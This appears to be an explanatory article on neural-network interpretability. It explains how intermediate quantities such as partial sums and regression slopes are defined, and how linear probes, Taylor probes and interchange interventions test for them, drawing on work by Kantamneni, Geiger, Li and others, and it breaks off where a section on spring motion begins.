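# Intermediate quantities in neural network computations: how they are defined as hidden variables and what probing can establish about them

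## Hidden states, probes and interventions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and corrects the weights a little each time. The network computes its output in many steps of arithmetic, and some of those steps may produce a quantity that has a meaning of its own. For example, a network that extends a row of points along a straight line might first work out the slope, and a network that adds three numbers might first add two of them. Such a value is called an intermediate quantity, or intermediate. It is a quantity I, distinct from the input X and the output Y, that lets one write the network's computation as Y = g(X, I), where g is the method that computes the answer from the input and the intermediate.

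Whether a given network has such an intermediate is a question for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Anyone who has the weights can print every number the network produces on the way to an answer, but there are many numbers and they have no labels. Researchers use probes to look for a slope or a partial sum in the network's hidden states, then intervene on those states to check what they have found.

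### Layers, positions and hidden states

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols), each at its own position. A lookup table turns each token into a starting vector, a list of numbers of fixed length called the token's embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. In the usual kind of language model, attention cannot move information from later positions to earlier ones. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

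A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a network holds at a given layer and position while it processes an input. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from six-token prompts. The model has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, so each prompt produces 72 hidden states, containing 55,296 numbers in total. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 2,880 numbers in each hidden state, so six tokens would produce 622,080 numbers.

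A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes something from it and adds the result, a rule that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes out for each position and layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state of only two numbers might start as the embedding (2, 0). If layer 1 adds (0, 3), the state becomes (2, 3). If layer 2 then adds (1, −3), it becomes (3, 0). Layer 2 has cancelled the 3 that layer 1 added, but the original 2 is still part of the first number.

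Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to it stays until a later layer cancels it, so attention can pick up information many layers after it was added. A quantity found at layer 9 may therefore come from an earlier layer. Copies of the inputs can also survive to late layers.

In a trained network, a quantity such as a partial sum is more likely to lie along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many slots in the vector, than in a single slot. One could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate the weights that interact with it to match, without changing the network's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect training to give each quantity its own slot. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes theoretical constructions that do roughly this. Each layer fills only slots that still hold zero, so the transformer resembles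 a simple program that sets each variable once.

In its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the single running sum with several parallel ones, which the network mixes together at every layer. A hidden state in these models is therefore several vectors instead of one. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single running sum and do not transfer directly to such designs.

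### Training and scoring a linear probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's hidden states, without changing the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and adds a constant. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they applied it to image classification networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

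Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and a researcher wants to know whether one of its hidden states carries the partial sum s = x + y. To keep the arithmetic short, let this hidden state have just two numbers, h₁ and h₂. She runs the network on inputs for which she can work out s herself, and records the hidden state each time. Four runs give the states (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), with partial sums 2, 4, 2 and 8. The probe has the form

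predicted s = a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c

and training picks the a, b and c that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible. Here the best choice is a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1. The predictions are then 1, 5, 3 and 7, each of them off by one.

The score that counts comes from held-out examples, which played no part in the training. The researcher freezes the probe and tries it on four new runs:

| Hidden state | True s | Predicted s | Error |
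|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| (3, 0) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The usual score for a numerical quantity is R-squared, which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. The probe's squared errors add up to 2. The average of the true values is 6, and predicting 6 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the two totals, or 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as the average scores 0. On held-out examples, the score can be negative if the probe does worse than the average.

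For a categorical quantity, such as yes or no, researchers instead report accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe gets right. If the question were only whether s is greater than 5, the same probe would be right three times out of four, and wrong only where it gives 6 and the true value is 5.

Testing a probe on held-out examples matters more when hidden states have more dimensions. A linear probe on GPT-2 small has 768 weights and a constant, so it can usually fit any labels on 769 training examples, even random ones. Alain and Bengio noted that measurements from a probe that overfits like this would be meaningless.

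A score also depends on the kind of probe. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes probing as choosing a probe from a family the researcher fixes beforehand, such as all linear probes. A richer family may recover a quantity that a linear probe misses, so any one result sets only a lower bound on what somebody could extract. "Encoded" here therefore means recoverable from hidden states by a stated family of probes.

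### Overwriting a hidden state

An intervention overwrites part of a hidden state during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which a tiny network computes a logical function of two inputs, and a positive output means "true". On the input (0, 1), one hidden unit takes the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Setting that unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true".

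The unit clearly affects the output, but this doesn't show what 1.34 stands for, since an experimenter can set the unit to any number, including one the network would never produce by itself. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, avoids this problem by taking the replacement from another run of the same network. The replacement is then a state the network does reach, and the experimenter knows which input led to it.

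Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure using a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. They test the hypothesis that the network stores x + y at some location and then adds z.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the contents of the location. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
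3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but put the saved contents in the location and let the later steps proceed from there.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference. An output of 15, the answer to the second sum, would mean that the location carries everything the output depends on. An output of 12 would fit the hypothesis, but a location that held y + z would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6), and so would one that held x + z (4 + 2 + 6). Taking the saved contents from (4, 8, 0) is a better test, because the hypothesis then predicts 4 + 8 + 3 = 15, and no other way of replacing some of the three numbers gives 15.

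A match on one pair of inputs is therefore never enough. Geiger and colleagues require a match on every ordered pair, and a thousand possible inputs give a million such pairs. Real networks seldom pass so strict a test, so researchers usually report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) is one of many papers to use this measure.

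Pîslar and colleagues ran the test on their version of GPT-2 small. At each layer they swapped a 256-dimensional part of the hidden state, which a search procedure had chosen to make the swaps agree with the hypothesis as often as possible. Up to layer 4 they could swap x, y or z separately. At layer 11 only a swap of the complete total worked. In the layers between, swaps of x + y agreed with the hypothesis more often than swaps of the other two partial sums, but not always. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that attention reaches only the current and earlier positions, so at the position of y the network has access to x but not yet to z. Even on this toy task, the hypothesis that the network first adds two numbers and then adds the third was only partly true.

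### Three kinds of question

Probes and interventions answer different questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the questions of interpretability with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished three kinds of causal question. On the adding network they look like this:

- What goes with what? Across many inputs, does the hidden state vary together with x + y?
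- What happens if this is changed? When an experimenter overwrites the hidden state, how does the output tend to shift?
- What would have happened in this very case? The network answered 6 to (1, 2, 3). Would it have answered 12 if the partial sum had been 9 and all else had stayed as it was?

An ordinary probe measures only correlation. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its three hidden values are x + y, x + y + z and z, and it outputs the second. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3. A probe on the first value recovers x + y exactly on every input (R-squared of 1). Yet if an experimenter overwrites that value with 9 or 900, the output is still 6.

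The distinction between the other two kinds of question is less sharp for networks than for most things. A researcher can rerun a network on the same input and change only one vector, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient again under the same conditions. Geiger and colleagues emphasize that a network is a closed system with nothing unobserved in it. Joshi and colleagues are stricter and hold that patching alone shows only what changes do under the tested conditions, and that a claim about a single case also needs a model of what stays fixed and how the parts interact. Both positions seem right about different things. Rerunning the network with another vector in place shows what the output would have been with that vector. A claim about what the output would have been "if the partial sum had been 9" also assumes that the vector represents the partial sum and nothing else, which no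 single rerun can establish.

Researchers often write as though they had answered a harder question than they did. In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, language models under human oversight graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half the claims allowed a stronger reading than their methods could support.

### Five separate claims

"This network adds x and y first" sounds like one claim. It contains five, and each needs evidence of its own.

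1. The partial sum is encoded: a stated class of probes can recover it from the hidden states.
2. The network computed it. If the hidden state merely holds copies of x and y side by side, a linear probe can do the addition itself and score just as well.
3. The network uses it, so that changing the partial sum inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.
4. The evidence singles out this algorithm. A network that adds y and z first gives the same answer to every sum, and there may be rivals that also pass whatever interventions the researchers tried.
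5. "The partial sum" is the right name. If x and y happened to be equal in every test input, "twice x" would fit the same results equally well.

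## Defining an intermediate quantity

All five claims assume that a network can contain something like "the partial sum". The equation Y = g(X, I) comes from *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* by Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), which also defines an intermediate as something the network uses during its computation. In the paper's simplest example, small transformers extend a list of points on a straight line through the origin. The input gives coordinates x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and ends with an x whose y is missing. Within each list, every y is the same multiple w of its x. If the network works out the slope w and multiplies the last x by it, then I is w and the method is g(X, w) = w·x.

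Nearly all of the content of this definition sits in the word "uses". The equation on its own rules out almost nothing.

### Why the equation alone is empty

The equation Y = g(X, I) can hold for any intermediate I computed from the input. Let f be the function the network computes, so that Y = f(X), and let I = h(X) for any function h. If we define the method as g(X, I) = f(X), which ignores I, the equation holds for every input. For example, given the point (2, 6) and the next x, 5, a network that extends lines outputs 15. We could define the intermediate as 2 + 5 = 7, the sum of the two x-coordinates, and the equation would still hold.

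It doesn't help to insist that g depend on I. Take

g(X, I) = f(X) + (I − h(X))

On the same input this gives 15 + (7 − 7) = 15. The extra term is zero on every input, so this method also fits perfectly, but it has nothing to do with how the network works.

The intermediate can also be just the input or the answer in a different form. If I is the input with every number doubled, g can halve the numbers and then do the whole computation. If I is the answer plus one, g only has to subtract one. Both choices satisfy the equation, but neither gives any information about the steps between input and output.

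Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1940s. Clark Hull had proposed a formula in which an animal's "habit strength" depends on four measurable things, including the number of rewards and the delay before each one. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) pointed out that one can regroup the terms of such a formula into 15 sets of intermediate variables that all give the same predictions. If habit strength is just one such grouping, it exists only "in the trivial sense that the law holds". A psychologist who takes it to be a state of the nervous system, however, is making a further claim, which could be false even if the formula fits every experiment. A claim about an intermediate quantity in a network is likewise about the network's internal state, so it could be false even if the formula correctly predicts every output.

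Anyone who has f can predict a network's answers on ordinary inputs without the intermediate quantity I. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, illustrates this kind of redundancy with floating. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's, but anyone can skip the term and compare the two quotients directly, with the same predictions. Hempel cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who argued that if the first link in a causal chain determines the second, and the second determines the third, one may as well study the third as a function of the first. But Skinner was criticizing theories whose middle link usually can't be observed or controlled, whereas the middle link in a network can be observed and controlled.

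### Pairs that ordinary inputs never produce

The equation is empty because the input already determines the intermediate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and any intervention together determine every hidden state and the output. Without an intervention, the input (2, 6, 5) always comes with the slope 3. Observing only inputs and outputs therefore never shows what the network does with that input and a slope of 4, so any value of g(X, 4) for that input is consistent with the observed behaviour.

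The network that adds three digits has 1,000 possible inputs, and the partial sum x + y can take 19 values, from 0 to 18. That makes 19,000 pairs of an input and a partial sum, of which only 1,000 occur in ordinary runs. The method "add z to the partial sum" gives an output for every pair. The method that ignores the partial sum gives the same output for the 1,000 pairs that occur and a different one for each of the other 18,000.

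A similar difficulty arises in mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, explain that such an analysis needs every relevant combination of cause and intermediate variable to have some chance of occurring. They studied how violence in childhood affects violence in later relationships among 6,224 university students when religious involvement is held at a high level. In 14 subgroups, there were few or no people with the required combination. For example, none of the 22 students who had experienced violence in childhood and whose parents had particular levels of education was highly religious. No statistical procedure can make up for a combination that is truly impossible, but Chatton and colleagues think these gaps are probably accidents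 of the sample.

A network computes only one value of the intermediate I for each input X, so running it on more inputs will never pair X with a different value I′. An intervention can create that pair by changing I to I′ inside the network and leaving X alone. These pairs give the definition its content, because calling I an intermediate with method g means predicting that the network would then output g(X, I′).

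Kantamneni and colleagues make this prediction the last of four criteria for whether a network uses a method. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) turn it into a score by averaging the squared differences between the output after an intervention and the output that g gives for the new value.

To change an intermediate quantity I, an experimenter has to know where the network holds it and how it is encoded. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a transformer might compute w·x as exp(log w + log x). With a slope w of 3 and an x of 5, such a network would hold log 3 ≈ 1.10, add log 5 ≈ 1.61, and get exp(2.71) ≈ 15. If an experimenter replaces 1.10 with log 4 ≈ 1.39, the output becomes 20, as expected under this method. If she writes in 4 itself, the output is about 273, and she might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the slope. A complete claim about an intermediate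 should therefore specify the quantity, the method, the hidden state that carries the quantity, and the encoding.

The network was not trained on pairs that never occur, so a wrong output after an intervention is ambiguous. Perhaps the network has no such intermediate, or perhaps it handles a slope of 4 badly when the point beside it implies a slope of 3. A correct output is much stronger evidence for the intermediate than a wrong output is against it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recommend testing causal claims on internal states outside the set that inputs produce, and the argument about g(X, I′) seems to require at least some tests of this kind.

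### Two routes to the same answer

In an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a network receives x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, and has to output y₂. It could compute the slope, y₁/x₁, and multiply it by x₂, or it could compute the ratio x₂/x₁ and multiply it by y₁.

| | Route one | Route two |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | w = 6/2 = 3 | w′ = 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Output | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2.5 × 6 = 15 |
| Output with the intermediate set to 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |

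Both routes compute y₁x₂/x₁, so they give the same output for every input. If x₂ is 7 instead of 5, route one gives 3 × 7 and route two gives 3.5 × 6, and both are 21. Their outputs differ only when someone sets the intermediate to a value that the input does not imply.

An interchange intervention can do this with a value the network computes itself. The input (1, 4, 4) is a convenient donor because both of its ratios are 4 and its own answer is 16. After the swap, a network on route one outputs 20 and a network on route two outputs 24. A network might instead multiply 6 by 5, then divide by 2. The donor's product is 16, so after the swap this network would output 8.

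The equation Y = w·x₂ is true of all three networks on every ordinary input. But the network that takes route two never computes w, so a probe for the slope may fail even though the network gets every answer right. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that even when a method fits a task perfectly, the network may not contain the method's intermediate. Other tasks have the same ambiguity. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) note in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* that a² − b² can also be computed as (a + b)(a − b).

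Language models seem to solve different two-step questions in different ways. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 (3B) tasks such as finding a word's opposite and translating that opposite into Spanish (*bogus*, *authentic*, *auténtico*). They looked only at questions where the model could answer each step separately, and converted its hidden states into scores for words to see whether the intermediate word appeared. The English opposite nearly always appeared when the model got the Spanish task right, but the director's name almost never appeared when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director.

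Across the tasks in this analysis, the intermediate word was either clearly present or clearly missing in 82% of the examples. It tended to be missing where a single fixed shift could move the model's vector for the question close to its vector for the answer, which suggests that the model had a shortcut. The model could also have represented the director in a form this readout cannot detect, but Khandelwal and Pavlick tried another readout and an intervention, and both results also suggested a shortcut. So the model may not use the director as an intermediate, even though it is a natural one for the question.

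### Ruling out trivial intermediates

The prediction about g(X, I′) rules out quantities that have no effect on the network's output, but not quantities that simply re-encode the input or the answer. For example, if an early layer holds the input with every number doubled, and we overwrite it with the doubled numbers of another input, the network gives that other input's answer, as the method predicts. A late layer that holds the answer plus one also passes the test.

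The definition therefore needs further conditions. Li and colleagues propose several for when a network has a world model. They define a world model as a simplified image of whatever produced the data, which a simple function can recover from the network's internal state. Their conditions apply fairly well to intermediate quantities, though each one has awkward cases.

An obvious requirement is that the network computed the quantity, but an intervention cannot show whether it did. For example, a hidden state might store x = 1 and y = 2 separately, and a later layer might add both to z = 3. An experimenter who believes the state holds the partial sum 3 tries to raise it to 9 by adding 3 to each stored value. The state now holds 4 and 5, and the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This matches the prediction of the method "add z to the partial sum", 9 + 3 = 12, even though the network never computed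 a partial sum.

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could compute it directly from the input. This condition is reasonable because the input may already contain the model. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of many facts about the world, including some geography. A network given these counts as input could pass them along and appear to have learned the map. Measurements over time can also contain the state of the system being measured. A swinging pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, and a theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, five successive readings of a single quantity contain a smoothly distorted copy of that state.

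But the partial sum x + y is a hard case for this condition. It is a linear function of the input, so if the simple functions are the linear ones, it could never count as learned, even in a network that adds x and y first. The condition should instead depend on whether the network has combined x and y. The relevant part of the hidden state holds the sum if it is the same for 1 and 8 as for 4 and 5, but if it differs, it holds information beyond the sum and may hold only copies of x and y.

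It also seems reasonable to exclude a mere relabelling of the input or output, but it is difficult to say what counts as one. Suppose a network receives 391, finds its prime factors 17 and 23, and outputs their sum, 40. Among products of two primes, the input and its factors determine each other, so the factors are mathematically just another label for 391. But finding them is not trivial. A relabelling therefore has to be something a *simple* function can undo, and which quantities are excluded depends on which functions one counts as simple.

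Li and colleagues reserve the word "emergent" for world models that no simple function can recover from the output. This excludes unsurprising findings, such as a representation of sentiment in a network trained to report the sentiment of a text. But it can also exclude quantities that the network uses in its computation. Suppose a network must report both the slope and the next point, and answers (3, 15). The condition excludes the slope because it is part of the output, even though the network may have multiplied 5 by it to get 15. The condition is therefore better at removing uninteresting findings than false ones.

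Later layers must also use the quantity, which excludes cases like the partial sum that Geiger and colleagues' small network held but never used. The "sentiment neuron" is a less clear case. Researchers at OpenAI found this single unit in 2017 in a network they had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing the unit at one made the network write positive text, and fixing it at zero made it write negative text. The network therefore uses the unit, but the unit falls far short of determining the next character, and no known g gives the character that should follow. Li and colleagues' answer is to make the claim about only one aspect of the output, in this case its sentiment.

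The conditions so far do not exclude the hidden states themselves. Suppose I is the full hidden state at layer 6, across all positions, and g is the remaining layers. The network computes I, every later layer depends on it, and g perfectly predicts the effect of any change to it. This is worthless as an explanation, so an intermediate must also be much simpler than the full state, and the method g must be simpler than the rest of the network.

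How much of the input a quantity discards is probably a better guide to its simplicity than how many numbers it contains. For the digits x = 4 and y = 5, the quantity 10x + y is 45, which is enough to recover both digits. It is a single number, like the partial sum x + y, but it has 100 possible values where the partial sum has 19, because it discards nothing. Some good candidates are also fairly large. For an oscillating spring, the intermediates that Kantamneni and colleagues consider are tables of four numbers.

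The translation between hidden states and a proposed algorithm must also be limited in complexity. Without a limit, according to a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), almost any network can be matched with any algorithm. Li and colleagues handle this by fixing the permitted families of functions in advance. Researchers who choose different families may still reach different conclusions about the same network. This seems unavoidable, because whether a translation is simple depends on its purpose.

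### Mediators, bottlenecks, directions and hidden variables

"Intermediate" is easy to confuse with "mediator", which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines as any causal node between input and output. A mediator can be a single neuron, a whole layer or a direction in the hidden state. Researchers usually measure its importance by its indirect effect, the output on a normal run minus the output after setting the mediator to another value. On route one, changing the slope from 3 to 4 has an indirect effect of 15 − 20 = −5.

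An experimenter can calculate such an effect for any neuron without knowing what the neuron represents. The claim that I is an intermediate adds the interpretation that its value is the slope, and the prediction that the output should change by 5 for each unit change in that value. In the study of students, the researchers knew what their mediator was from the start because they had asked people about their religious involvement. Mediators in a network are not labeled in advance, and most of the work is finding the right ones.

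A bottleneck is an intermediate that determines the output by itself, so that Y = g(I) and the input no longer matters. Li and colleagues call a world model with this property "causally complete". The slope is not a bottleneck, because a slope of 3 gives 15 when the last x is 5 and 21 when it is 7. The film's director would be a bottleneck for the birth-year question, because the title adds nothing once the model has the director. Any intermediate becomes a bottleneck when combined with whatever else the method needs, which for the slope gives the pair (3, 5). The distinction affects what a swapping experiment can show. Swapping a bottleneck gives the donor's answer, as swapping the entire state would, so we learn little about what the swapped part represents. Swapping the slope alone gives 20, which neither network run gives on its own.

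One place to look for an intermediate quantity is along a feature direction. In a LessWrong post, Hänni describes features as functions of the input that a simple map can read off a network's activations, such as the position along some direction. He adds that this description is incomplete, because there are infinitely many such functions and the network computes with only some of them. He calls all the functions that can be read off this way "prefeatures", whether or not the network uses them.

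Emneby and colleagues show that a probe can predict a quantity accurately even when interventions along its direction fail to shift the model's answer as expected. They trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the hidden states of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then ran interchange interventions along each probe's direction to test whether the model's answer moved towards the donor's decade. An ordinary least-squares probe accounted for about 93% of the variation in birth years, but swaps along its direction did no better than leaving the model unchanged. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights accounted for about 75%, but swaps along its direction roughly halved the error.

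Those percentages come from the 8,000 examples used to train the probes, and each probe had 4,096 weights, so the 93% certainly includes some overfitting. But Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could list every input of up to eight tokens, so an unlucky sample cannot fully explain it. The network may use a quantity through a different direction from the one that best predicts it.

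An intermediate also doesn't have to lie along a direction. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues point out that when their probes don't detect the slope, the hidden state may still contain it in a form that takes further processing to extract. They consider it unlikely that a transformer would use a quantity in such a form, because each of its steps begins with a linear reading of the hidden state. This is a plausible guess about transformers, but it isn't part of the definition of an intermediate.

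Finally, hidden variables of the data differ from intermediates of the computation. Whoever generates the lists of points first picks a slope, then uses it to calculate each y. The slope is a hidden variable of the data because it helped produce the input but isn't included in it. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) defines learning a world model as approximately recovering such variables, which a network may or may not do. On route two, the network doesn't use the slope. It instead computes x₂/x₁, a ratio that wasn't used to generate the points.

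Even when a network estimates the slope, its estimate and the true value are different quantities. Suppose the true slope is 3 but random error has turned the first point into (2, 6.4). The only slope a network can work out from this is 3.2, so on route one it will answer 3.2 × 5 = 16. The intermediate is 3.2, and training can't make the network recover 3 from this input. Everything inside a network is a function of its input, so an intermediate can be an estimate of a hidden variable that the input doesn't determine, but not the variable itself. An intermediate can also be a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states of the process that generated the data.

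Kantamneni and colleagues use only noise-free data in their physics experiments, where the true slope and the network's best estimate are the same. In a language model, the true value of a quantity and the model's estimate of it often differ. Emneby and colleagues trained their probes on people's true birth years, and note that this is not the same as training on the years the model would give. When the model has a person's birth year wrong, its intermediate, if it has one, is the year it would give, not the true year.

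## The regression slope and the harmonic oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues defined intermediates to find out how a transformer predicts the motion of a weight on a spring. Several textbook methods can predict this motion, and each has its own intermediate. They first developed their tests on points along a line, where the slope is the only intermediate to look for.

### Probing for the slope

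The data for the line task are 5,000 series of 65 points, each with its own slope w between −0.75 and 0.75. The x-coordinates come from the same range. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers on these series, one for each combination of 1 to 5 layers and hidden states of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers. *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), the journal version of the study, adds that the networks follow the design of GPT language models but take in raw numbers instead of looking up tokens in a table. To keep the networks easy to analyse, the researchers used one attention head per layer and left out layer normalization, a step that rescales hidden states to a standard size. The networks also worked for positive and negative slopes of magnitude 0.75 to 1, which are steeper than any in training.

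A linear probe can miss a slope that the network encodes in another form. Suppose one number in the hidden state is w², the square of the slope. For the slopes −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it is 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36. Each value goes with two opposite slopes, so the best linear probe predicts 0 every time and has an R-squared of 0.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore devised what they call a Taylor probe. It looks for a combination of powers of the slope,

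f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state can match. A standard statistical procedure, canonical correlation analysis, picks the coefficients and the weights together so that the two sides correlate as strongly as possible. In the example it would choose a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 and reach a perfect score. With enough powers, f can come close to any continuous function of a bounded slope, though Kantamneni and colleagues never went beyond the fifth.

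Because of this flexibility, a high score shows only that some function of the slope is readable, and that function may carry less information than the slope itself. For example, a network that held only w² would need to get the sign of w from somewhere else before it could extend a falling line. Adding powers also can't lower the score on the training examples, because the procedure can always set the extra coefficients to zero.

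In practice, two powers of the slope were enough. Larger networks mostly held the slope in a form that a linear probe could read, while in many of the smaller ones neither kind of probe found it. Three networks showed signs of holding the square of the slope: those with 5 layers and 2 numbers per hidden state, 4 layers and 32 numbers, and 2 layers and 8 numbers. When the slope was readable, it was often most readable in an attention layer. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that attention may be pooling the estimates from all the earlier points.

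They explain the effect of size with the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which says that a larger network starts with more random parts and so is more likely to have one that is a good start. In an earlier report on the same experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest that a large network has room to store the slope inefficiently, while a small one has to compress it. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the larger networks were easier to interpret, at least with these tools.

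### Forcing the slope to 0.5

A probe can read the slope w perfectly from a hidden state that mostly encodes something else. For example, let the state be the two numbers (w, 3u), where u is unrelated to w and has the same variance. A linear probe that gives the second number zero weight scores 1. To test whether any hidden state mainly encodes the slope, Kantamneni and colleagues also ran the regression in the other direction. Their reverse probe predicts every number in the hidden state from w and w², and its score is the share of the state's variance that the slope explains. In the example, the score is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, because 3u has nine times the variance of w.

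In many of the networks, the slope explained a large share of some hidden state. The reverse probe can also be used to intervene, since it produces a hidden state for any chosen slope. Kantamneni and colleagues gave it a slope of 0.5, wrote the resulting hidden state into the network, and divided the network's output by the last x to find the slope that the output implied. For example, if the last x is 0.4 and the intervention works, the output should become 0.2, whatever the slope of the earlier points.

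The intervention worked in 4 of the 25 networks, partly worked in 5, and failed in 16. In two of the five partial successes, the implied slopes were a nonlinear function of the intended slopes. Networks that seemed to hold the square of the slope gave implied slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the overwritten state held w² = 0.25 and the sign came from elsewhere. This seems better described as a success for w² than as a partial success for w.

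Some of the failures are also unsurprising, because the reverse probe has nothing useful to write into a network where the probes found no slope. Such a network may compute the answer another way, such as by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁, or it may represent the slope in a form the probes can't detect.

### The four criteria

From these experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues drew up four criteria for whether a network uses a method g that has a unique intermediate I:

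1. *Encoding.* If the network uses g, its hidden states should encode I.
2. *Performance.* If the network uses g, it should perform better when I is better represented.
3. *Explained variance.* If and only if the network uses g, I should explain almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. *Intervention.* If and only if the network uses g, it should be possible to change I to I′ in the hidden states and so change the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

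They call the evidence from encoding and performance correlational, that from explained variance weakly causal, and that from intervention strongly causal.

If a network uses I, it must encode I, so the encoding criterion is sound provided the probes can detect the form in which the network holds I. Encoding I doesn't show that the network uses it, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't claim that it does.

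The performance criterion is weaker evidence than it seems that a network uses the slope. In the best networks, prediction error and probe error fell together as the network saw more points. One reason to expect this, given in the earlier report, is that the last x reaches the later layers unchanged, so the slope is the only unknown the network has to work out. But it also has to multiply the slope by x, which a transformer can only do approximately, so two networks could encode the slope equally well and still differ in how accurately they multiply. More points and more layers may also improve the predictions and the encoding for separate reasons, in which case they would improve together even in a network that used another method.

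"If and only if" fails in both directions for explained variance. Suppose the state is again (w, 3u) and a later layer multiplies the first number by x. The network uses the slope, yet the slope explains only 10% of the state's variance. In a network without layer normalization, we can divide the weights that write the second number by 9 and multiply the weights that read it by 9 without changing any output. The state is now (w, u/3), and the slope explains 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%, of its variance. The score depends on how large the other numbers in the state are, which doesn't affect whether the network uses w.

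Conversely, a quantity can explain 100% of a hidden value's variance even when the network doesn't use that quantity to compute its answer. This was true of x + y in the small network discussed earlier.

Explained variance is not even weak causal evidence, because measuring it doesn't involve changing anything in the network. If the hidden state is a single number and both probes are linear, the forward and reverse probes have the same R-squared, the square of the correlation between the two quantities, so reversing the regression can't add causal evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues argue from training instead. They find it unclear why part of a network would be devoted to storing w if the network did not use it. That is a reasonable expectation, but it holds only loosely in their own experiments. According to the earlier report, the slope explained equal shares of the variance in the hidden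 states of two 4-layer networks, one with 2 numbers per state and the other with 8, but the intervention succeeded far better in one than in the other.

The intervention criterion comes closest to the definition of an intermediate, and a successful intervention is fairly good evidence that the network uses the slope. For example, setting the encoded slope to 0.5 might make the network output 0.5 times x for every series. The test would still need to include other values, because a method has to give the right output for all of them.

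The criterion is also too strict, because a network that uses the slope can still fail it. The network might keep a second copy of the slope that the experimenter doesn't change. The reverse probe also replaces the network's state with an average state for the given slope, which erases anything else stored there. The 16 failures are therefore weak evidence that those networks don't use the slope. The earlier report says the ideal proof would be to find the multiplication in the weights, but that this takes too long to do for every hypothesis.

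### Three ways to predict a spring

A weight on a spring has a position x and a velocity v, and it obeys

acceleration = −ω²x − 2γv

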